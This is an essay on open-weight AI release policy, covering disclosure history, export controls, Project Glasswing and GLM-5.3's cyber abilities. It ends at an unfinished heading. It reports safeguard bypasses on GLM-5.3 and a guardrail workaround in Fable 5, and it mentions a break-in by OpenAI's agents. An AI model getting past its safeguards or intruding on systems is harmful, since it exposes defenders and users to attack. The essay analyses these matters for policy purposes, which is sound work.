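The numbers in this example are invented. A company has a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and it expects a rival to publish an equally good one in five months. If the company published its weights today, attackers would use them to cause $50 million of damage a month. After defenders had used the model for five months to repair their software, the damage would fall to $20 million a month. While the weights stay private, hospitals, small firms and researchers miss out on $30 million a month in benefits.

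If the company withholds the weights but gives defenders access straight away, the defenders finish their repairs just as the rival publishes. Withholding then prevents five months of damage at $50 million a month, or $250 million, but loses $150 million in benefits, for a net gain of $100 million.

If the company withholds the weights but defenders don't start their repairs until the rival publishes, the five bad months still happen, but five months later. Over two years, withholding reduces total damage by $100 million, from $630 million to $530 million. It still loses $150 million in benefits, so the delay does $50 million more harm than good.

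The result also depends on which attackers have to wait. If attackers responsible for half the damage already have a stolen copy, withholding avoids only $125 million of damage even when defenders use the time well, and the company would do slightly better to publish. Withholding could again be the better choice, even if it delayed far fewer attackers, if a single attack might cause billions of dollars of damage.

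A short delay can therefore be worthwhile if people use it to reduce the eventual harm. Anthropic used its restrictions on Mythos Preview this way. Fasano and colleagues report that vetted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable open models appeared, although finding a vulnerability is only the first step toward fixing it.

Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a defender finishes in time. Let μ be the rate per year at which defenders put protection in place, λ the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute by themselves, and τ the number of years until publication. A typical defender is ready before both events with probability

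μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With the paper's illustrative values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a four-month delay gives a defender about a 50 per cent chance of being ready, and a seven-month delay about 63 per cent. If defenders were five times slower, a four-month delay would give them about a 13 per cent chance. Speeding up defenders may be more practical than lengthening the delay, because a developer can pay for repairs but cannot control when its rivals publish.

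### Export controls and published weights

Governments can try to lengthen a delay by controlling what companies send abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these controls can still work after developers have started publishing weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place where someone still controls something others need, such as a factory that makes advanced chips.

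Export controls are easy to apply to a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers. The order took effect immediately because one company controlled access and had to obey American law.

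Once an AI model's weights are public, no government can recall the copies in other countries. The United States had a similar problem with encryption. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program that encrypts email, and it soon spread abroad even though American rules restricted the export of strong encryption. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996.

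American officials seem to have accepted this limit for AI. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted weights that anyone could download. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

Controls on chips may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but as Commey points out, they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Similarly, China's rules on public AI services bind providers at home but give it no power over copies of Chinese models abroad.

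Chip controls may also limit who can run a published model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, which is more than most criminals or small countries have available. But people can rent processors, or pay a company that already runs the model. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices, and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

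## Does openness help defenders more than attackers?

For a similar sum, a company can have an open model attack a copy of its own network, then repair the flaws the model finds before a criminal exploits them. Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on which side acts on it first. People were already arguing about this question in relation to door locks in 1851.

### Hobbs and the London locks

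Alfred Hobbs, an American locksmith, came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851 to promote locks made by the New York firm Day & Newell. In July he opened one of Chubb's famous "detector" locks in front of witnesses in about 25 minutes. For decades, the Bramah company had displayed a lock in its Piccadilly window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Hobbs opened that one too, after about 51 hours of work over 16 days.

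Some people complained that publicity of this kind taught burglars their trade. An 1853 treatise on locks, which the science writer Charles Tomlinson edited from Hobbs's material, replied that burglars "know already much more than we can teach them". It added that dishonest people would probably be the first to use a weakness anyway, so honest people needed to hear about it.

The claim about burglars is doubtful, since few of them had Hobbs's skill or could have spent 51 hours on a lock. The claim that honest people could use the news is stronger, because makers improved their locks and a worried banker could buy a new one. Hobbs soon started a lock company in London and could sell him one. A few years later another American, Linus Yale Jr., opened the Day & Newell lock as well.

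But an old lock stays on its door until somebody replaces it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a similar dispute from 2003, when a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. Someone with an ordinary key to one door could work out the master key. The researcher said the only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and they had a better case than Hobbs's critics, because building owners could do little with the warning.

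### What Kerckhoffs kept secret

The most quoted principle in this debate comes from military codes. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born language teacher in Paris, published six requirements for an army's cipher. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. An army has to give its cipher to many officers, and the enemy will eventually capture a manual or a machine. The army can then change the key, a short piece of secret information that determines how the cipher scrambles a message, but it can't quickly replace the whole cipher.

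A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. An attacker who knew the entire design and tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Publishing the design therefore helps attackers very little unless the cipher has a weakness that lets them skip most of that work, and publication lets experts look for such weaknesses. When the US government chose a new standard cipher between 1997 and 2000, it published 15 candidates and invited cryptographers everywhere to attack them.

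Kerckhoffs's principle still relies on secrecy, because the key must stay secret. It doesn't imply that publishing a cipher makes it strong, since a public design that no expert has examined may be terrible. It also allows cryptographers to hide the design as an extra precaution, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) still classifies some of its ciphers.

AI researchers borrowed heavily from computer security when they argued about GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped copy the model, told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, and he criticised OpenAI for waiting several. Kerckhoffs's principle supports the case for releasing models less than it may seem to. A published cipher stays safe because its users hold a secret key that they can change. Someone who publishes a model's weights has no equivalent of that key, because the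 dangerous ability is in the weights and anyone can remove the safeguards. The principle is more useful to a bank that someone might use such a model to attack. The bank should assume that attackers know what software it runs.

### Deadlines for software makers

In the 1990s, people who found a software flaw often told the maker privately, and the maker often did nothing. Some finders lost patience and began publishing everything immediately, which the makers called reckless. Economists at Carnegie Mellon University later tested both sides' factual claims.

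In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and colleagues estimated that software makers were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once a flaw was public. If that chance stayed constant over time, publication would cut an average wait of 100 days to about 40. The data came from CERT/CC, a centre that collects reports of software flaws, and from a public database. Makers fixed severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source developers were faster than companies with closed code. The study was not an experiment, and people may have been more willing to publish flaws that were easy to fix, but a second set of data gave similar results.

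Publicity about flaws costs companies money, which may explain their haste. Telang and Sunil Wattal found in a 2007 study that a software company's shares fell by about 0.6 per cent on average when somebody announced a flaw in its product.

In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang analyzed attacks recorded on decoy computers. On average, flaws that were both public and patched attracted more attacks than secret flaws did. After allowing for the passage of time, they found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks. When a patch was the first public sign of a flaw, however, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. Attackers can learn from a patch that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, before many users have installed the patch. Because the decoys recorded only attacks, the study can't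 show how much damage the jump caused.

Attackers can exploit a flaw after a patch is released but before everyone installs it, as happened in 2017. In March, Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly exploited for more than five years without telling the company. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the agency, including one that used the flaw. In May, attackers used that tool to spread a program called WannaCry, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Secrecy had left Windows users exposed for years, and openness still didn't protect the hospitals that had not installed the patch, which was two months old by then.

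Most of the industry settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, sets a deadline, and publishes the flaw when the deadline passes, whether or not the maker has a patch ready. CERT/CC adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, adopted a 90-day one in 2014. By 2019, makers had met the deadline for 95.8 per cent of the flaws that Project Zero reported.

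Arora, Telang and Hao Xu gave a theoretical reason for deadlines in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). A software maker bears only part of the damage an attack does to its customers, so without pressure it will usually patch later than is best for society. A shorter deadline pushes it to patch sooner. The arrangement relies on a few weeks of secrecy, but also on a believable threat of publication at the end.

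### When a fix exists and spreads

Shevlane and Dafoe warn that this success may not carry over to other fields. They argue that how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether the attackers could use the knowledge and whether they would get it anyway. Attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" gain most, because they are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Defenders also gain only if they lacked the knowledge and can use it. Their gain also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everybody to adopt it.

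Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately ignore the argument that another group will soon publish the same result. They want researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to do. This rule is useful when several groups could each use the others as an excuse to publish, but less useful when a group knows that a rival is about to publish, because delaying its own paper would protect nobody.

Most software flaws do well on these tests. Attackers could often find the flaw themselves, a programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, and computers can install it automatically over the internet. The speed of the last step makes an enormous difference. Suppose a few criminals already use a secret flaw and do *a* dollars of damage a month. If somebody publishes the flaw with a patch, more criminals will use it, and the damage starts at *b* dollars a month but falls as people install the patch.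 If they take *w* months on average and the share still unprotected after *t* months is e^(−t/w), total damage over *T* months is

*aT* with secrecy, and *bw*(1 − e^(−T/w)) with publication.

Let *a* be $1 million, *b* be $10 million and *T* be 36 months. Secrecy then costs $36 million. If people install the patch after two months on average, publication costs about $20 million and is the better choice. If the fix is a new lock that owners install after ten years on average, publication costs about $311 million. These figures are invented and leave out the chance that someone else would have revealed the secret during the three years.

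The same tests weigh against publishing a method for making a virus more contagious. Few attackers could discover it on their own, and efforts to develop a vaccine may take years or fail, as they have so far for HIV. Knowing the method may also do little to help defenders protect people. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly point out that the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker against nuclear weapons. By contrast, vaccine developers could use the coronavirus genome at once. A single rule for publishing all biology research would therefore be too broad.

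For AI, Shevlane and Dafoe worried mainly about attacks that exploit people's habits. They cited criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This worked because people normally trust a voice they recognise, and no software patch can change that habit. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They wrote this in 2020, before AI models were good at finding software flaws. Programmers can patch the flaws these models find, but perhaps not as fast as the models find them.

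### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The model could find flaws in software and build complete, working attacks on its own. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, reports Anthropic's figure that the model produced 181 usable attacks on the Firefox browser, compared with two from the company's previous best model. Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model.

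Anthropic instead gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could search their own software before attackers had a similar one. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* lists Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that it would add about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that an attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

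According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found 10,000 or more flaws by 22 May, all of high or critical severity, the two most serious ratings. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The table combines data from Anthropic's report and its public dashboard, which a post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) quoted at the time.

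| Open-source flaws by 22 May 2026 | All | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| The model flagged | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| People checked | No figure | 1,752 |
| People confirmed as real | No figure | 1,587 |
| People confirmed as high or critical | No figure | 1,094 |
| Maintainers received | 1,596 | 530 |
| Maintainers patched | 97 | 75 |

Maintainers had patched only about 6 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic points out that most reports were still well inside the 90-day deadline, and that it may have missed some unannounced patches. It also concedes that it was adding to the work of an overloaded system. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

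Many maintainers were tired of AI-written reports before Glasswing began. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, announced that the project would stop paying cash rewards for reported flaws because too many people were sending in worthless reports written by chatbots.

Repairs were also delayed before maintainers heard about the flaws, because people had to check and describe each one first. Anthropic expected about 3,900 of the flagged flaws to prove real and serious, but only 530 had reached a maintainer. Companies that could repair their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product patched over 2,100 flaws with a model that was already on general sale. The head start therefore seems to have helped organisations with paid programmers most.

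The essay on Schneier's blog calls the decision to restrict the model responsible but argues that the public could not judge it. In April Anthropic had not said how often the model raised false alarms, and similar models had reported plausible but nonexistent flaws in correct code. The May figures partly address this, since people rejected only about 9 per cent of the serious flaws they checked, but they had checked fewer than a third of those reported. The essay also argues that 50 large organisations can't replace the expertise of the whole research community. With the model's help, a specialist in medical devices or factory controls might find dangerous flaws that neither Anthropic nor its partners would think to look for. That is a good argument for giving more specialists access, which the June expansion did to some extent.

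Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, was harsher. He noted that almost nothing had been patched, found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic withholds details because attackers could use them against unpatched software, which is the usual reason for coordinated disclosure, but outsiders cannot check the claims until the patches are out. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but gave no evidence in that post. Mozilla's experience is evidence against that claim, as is the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

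In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need access to the best tools. Anthropic later assessed that the first comparable open model had arrived in about three months, when Glasswing had around 200 partners.

### An open model that builds attacks

The open model was GLM-5.3. Z.ai also gave defenders a head start, but a very short one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, under a licence that allows almost any use.

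In their report of 29 September for Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview and tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. In simulations, simple methods got past these safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. They conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious people can do, though they acknowledge that defenders can also benefit from the model.

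In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A difference that small could easily be chance. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, found a larger gap in its own tests, perhaps because it compared the model with Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

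Testers without Anthropic's commercial interest also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute, in an evaluation published on 30 October, found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once and never refused. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

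None of these tests measures real damage. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has long worked on open models, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but a month is a short time, and victims usually can't tell which model an intruder used. Joshua Saxe, who co-founded a security company, argues in ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* that AI has so far favoured defenders, partly because they have used it to remove flaws in bulk. He also expects governments to train open models like GLM into far more powerful weapons.

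A software developer who writes as jyn, in *a year to fix security*, notes Anthropic's financial motive but thinks the company is right about open models. In jyn's view, defenders can now use AI to find and fix flaws faster than ever, and the hard part is getting the fixes onto everyone's machines, a step attackers don't have to wait for.

### An open model in an emergency

Two months before Anthropic's report, Hugging Face turned to the open model GLM-5.2 after closed models' safeguards blocked its investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's own *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms this and explains that an investigator has to show the model the intruder's commands, which look the same whether an investigator or an attacker sends them. The staff used GLM-5.2 to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which they say took hours instead of the usual days.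 Using an open model also kept the stolen passwords and keys in those records from passing through another company's servers, which vetted access to a hosted model would not have done.

Hugging Face hosts open models and so has an interest in the matter, but its statement is more restrained than that interest might suggest. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

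The lack of refusals that helped Hugging Face would also help a criminal. The safety group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the same test. But OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the models involved in this incident were its own, so a ban on open weights would not have stopped them. It would also have taken away the tool that Hugging Face used to investigate.

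The case supports publishing models about as strong as GLM-5.2 more than it supports publishing stronger ones. Hugging Face needed help reading a long record of an intruder's actions, and it got that help from a model that was months behind the best closed ones, as CAISI also found. The task did not require a model as good as GLM-5.3 at building new attacks.

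## Who gains power when access is limited?

Hugging Face could investigate the break-in on its servers only because it had a model that no other company could limit or switch off. Restricting access can reduce misuse, but whether or not it does, it leaves the people it excludes dependent on whoever controls access.

The work of Barth, Murphy and Gusterson suggests three predictions about restricted knowledge. Its guardians should gain standing by keeping others out, even if what they guard is harmless. Secrecy should make the knowledge seem more important than it is. Outsiders should be unable to check what the guardians tell them, so mistakes and abuses should last longer than they would in the open. Any of these predictions could be false, and they need testing on states before anyone applies them to AI companies, because men's houses in New Guinea are very different from government departments.

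### Secret from the moment of creation

American government information usually becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead made information about atomic weapons and the production of their material secret from the start, unless the government decided to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and officials have applied the rule even to private citizens who never saw a government document.

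Senator Brien McMahon's original atomic energy bill had a section on the "dissemination" of information. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, Congress turned it into a section on "control". The final Act gave a new Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians the power to decide what to release, on evidence that only people with clearances could see. Outsiders could hardly appeal, because they would first have to know what the commission was withholding. The Act also cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb, and Congress did not fully restore cooperation on weapons until 1958.

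Control over clearances gave the commission power over its own experts. In 1954 it withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory and had later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. His lawyer had no clearance, so he could not see some of the documents used against Oppenheimer. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

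The commission also used secrecy to protect its reputation. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the bomb programme injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients. In April 1947 a commission official wrote that documents about experiments on people should be secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The patients' names and much of the detail came out only in the 1990s, through a newspaper investigation and a presidential committee. This is strong evidence that abuses last longer when outsiders can't check for them. The same officials could hide embarrassing information in the same way as bomb designs, though that isn't a reason to publish the designs.

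Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Act as a possible model for AI research. They point out that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that no other group is publicly known to have one, and they suggest that secrecy may have helped. That is plausible, but the shortage of plutonium and enriched uranium explains much of that record. The secrets concerned something important, but people still overrated them if James Frank was right about the popular belief in a simple bomb secret.

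### A magazine and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the government asked a court to enforce the born-secret rule against the magazine *The Progressive*. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, had visited weapons plants, interviewed people and read public sources to work out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb for an article. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's secrets, received a copy of his draft and declared about a fifth of it secret. The government sued after the editors refused to cut that material.

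Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, had to rule on evidence he was poorly placed to assess. Cabinet members and the physicist Hans Bethe supported the government. Several physicists from government laboratories supported the magazine and thought the main ideas were already available. Some of the evidence was secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances to read it but could not discuss it with their clients.

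Warren banned publication in March. He reasoned that ruling wrongly against the magazine would limit its freedom, while ruling wrongly against the government might contribute to a nuclear war that left nobody with any rights. Because the possible harm was so large, the decision depended heavily on how likely it was, and Warren had to rely on experts who disagreed about that.

The magazine appealed. While it waited, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons report with closely related information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, left there because of an official's mistake. Warren kept the ban in place. In September another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a computer programmer's letter that contained similar information. The government dropped the case, *The Progressive* published the article, and the appeal court never ruled.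 Mark and Scher call it the only case in which a court has directly addressed born secrets, and the decision does not bind other courts.

By suing, officials made the article more important, because they confirmed to foreign weapons designers that some of its theory was right. Without the lawsuit, those designers would have had only an amateur's theory in a small political magazine. Nobody has shown that any country used the article to build a hydrogen bomb, though a country that did would be unlikely to admit it.

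### Codes outside the agency

Until the 1970s the NSA had little competition in American cryptography. Then university researchers began to publish serious work. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned a professional society of engineers that publishing or presenting cryptography research could break the law on arms exports. He wrote as a private citizen, and the agency denied that it had prompted him to write. That autumn, on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference while the students stood silently beside him. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, a cipher device by the Wisconsin professor George Davida and a cheap voice scrambler.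 It lifted both orders within months after public protests.

The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then tried negotiation. Under an arrangement that began in 1981, authors could send their papers to the NSA before publication, the agency could ask for changes, and an advisory committee would consider disagreements. Davida, a member of the group that proposed this, dissented because he thought any such restraint was unnecessary. But authors were in a far better position than Morland, because the scheme was voluntary and they could hear the agency's reasons before making the final decision themselves.

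The Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the US government adopted in 1977, shows how long it can take to check the claims of those who restrict knowledge. IBM designed it with advice from the NSA, and neither would fully explain some of the tables the cipher uses to scramble a message. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables, and they also thought the key was too short.

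The critics were wrong about the tables. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful method of attacking ciphers, and the tables resisted it unusually well. One of IBM's designers later confirmed that his team had known the method in 1974 and had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. But the critics were right about the key. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. Secrecy hurt the NSA as well as its critics, because for years the agency could not clear itself of an unfair suspicion about the tables.

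Guardians of secret knowledge do not always gain standing from it. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography by 1974, but the agency did not reveal this until 1997. The public got the method only because outsiders reinvented it, and by 1997 those outsiders had the patents, the prizes and most of the credit.

### What American courts allow

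Daniel Bernstein took the dispute over cryptography to court in the 1990s. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it. A district court ruled in his favour on the grounds that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeal court agreed in 1999 but then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could hear the case. The government relaxed its rules before that hearing took place, so the case set no binding precedent.

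Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that AI researchers write and discuss, but not model weights. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that machines run, and say the appeal court declined to protect it. The judges expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any. The comparison still makes sense, because nobody reads weights to learn an author's ideas. However, the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

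The kind of restriction matters. Classifying AI research would forbid people to publish it, which lawyers call a prior restraint and courts presume to be unconstitutional. Under a test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated such destruction. A government lawyer could now cite the attack on Hugging Face, but the company detected and survived the break-in, which is far from irreparable damage to the nation.

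Licensing the release of models would be easier to defend. If a court thought the licences restricted speech, Mark and Scher say, it would look for four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing a release
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

A rule that ignored the content of a model's answers might not need all of these. A rule aimed at particular content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, would have to be narrow and serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think such a rule is possible. They cite a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They favour restriction but concede that Congress would probably have to pass a new law and that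 ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI.

### Eighteen days in June

When the government used existing export law against Anthropic in June 2026, the company got few of these safeguards. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its restricted model Mythos 5 with extra guardrails for public use. On 12 June, a government letter barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

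The longer text in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026) adds that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's guardrails, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the tip came from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said almost nobody in his industry thought the order had a factual basis.

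Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from people who agreed with the company. The government may have had better evidence, but outsiders couldn't tell, as we would expect from the ethnography.

On 26 June officials let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. For four more days, some customers had the more dangerous model while nobody could use the safer one. The Commerce Department lifted both controls on 30 June. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic agreed to look harder for security risks, report malicious use and work with officials on future releases, and the department kept the right to bring the controls back. The department therefore had more influence over Anthropic's next models at the end of the month than at the start. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable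 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised other developers to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality.

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, warns that governments can use such controls to punish companies. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused the June order, and the order's early end is some evidence against a campaign to punish the company. But it is hard to rule out a bad motive when officials don't have to state their reasons.

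Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). That is a good standard, and Anthropic had recently fallen short of it. When it suspected a customer of trying to copy Fable 5's abilities through distillation, its system passed the request to an older, weaker model without telling the customer. The Stimson Center reports that Anthropic apologised after researchers objected, and made the switch visible on 11 June.

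### Twenty approved customers

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI agreed to the administration's request to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) says there were about 20 of them and that OpenAI had not named any. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

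Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained of "No law. No process. No oversight." An executive order earlier that month had set up a framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but it was unfinished and voluntary. OpenAI would have found it awkward to refuse two weeks after the government had forced a rival to withdraw its best products.

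Early access to a strong model is worth money, so whoever approves the customers has something valuable to give away. A company outside the twenty could not easily object, because it did not know who had been let in or why. Deciding whom to exclude gave administration officials standing, even though they may have chosen well and the arrangement was brief. OpenAI expected to widen access within weeks.

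### Beijing's unfinished rules

The Stimson Center also thinks the June order gave other countries a reason to choose Chinese AI, since Washington had shown that it could cut off American models. But people who want the next Chinese open model depend on Beijing to allow its release. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argued in August that the Chinese government had not decided how to balance openness and control. President Xi Jinping had called for both in one July speech. Webster thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests might lead to a crackdown, but doubted that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches the internet closely.

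On 16 October two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that met any one of three tests:

- it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it is at a "global leading" level, meaning in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

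No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by late October, but four, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the controls also depend on whether the developer trained the model on "important data", a legal category for data whose leak could harm national security or the economy.

The draft would still allow open release. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports that the Commerce Ministry has promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI and plans to exempt technology that is already public. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs without a licence. The rules would be strictest for installing a controlled model on someone else's servers abroad, and lightest for app and API access, which a Chinese company can cut off later.

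The ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control and stop attacks on critical systems. The state-run Global Times, in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), says the revision is routine and that export control is a sovereign right. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, but is not doing so.

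Exporters have had to register since the day of the announcement. An account linked to state television claimed that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). A month later, the law firm Akin wrote in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that it was still unclear which activities required registration. On 3 December, another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the controls as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

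Chinese companies started holding back before the proposed export ban was final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba introduced its new flagship model without publishing the weights. Safety may have been part of the reason. Tencent's chief AI scientist said models would soon be able to do real harm, and the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Still, a government that leaves its rules vague can get companies to hold back more than a clear rule would require.

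### Models that never leave the company

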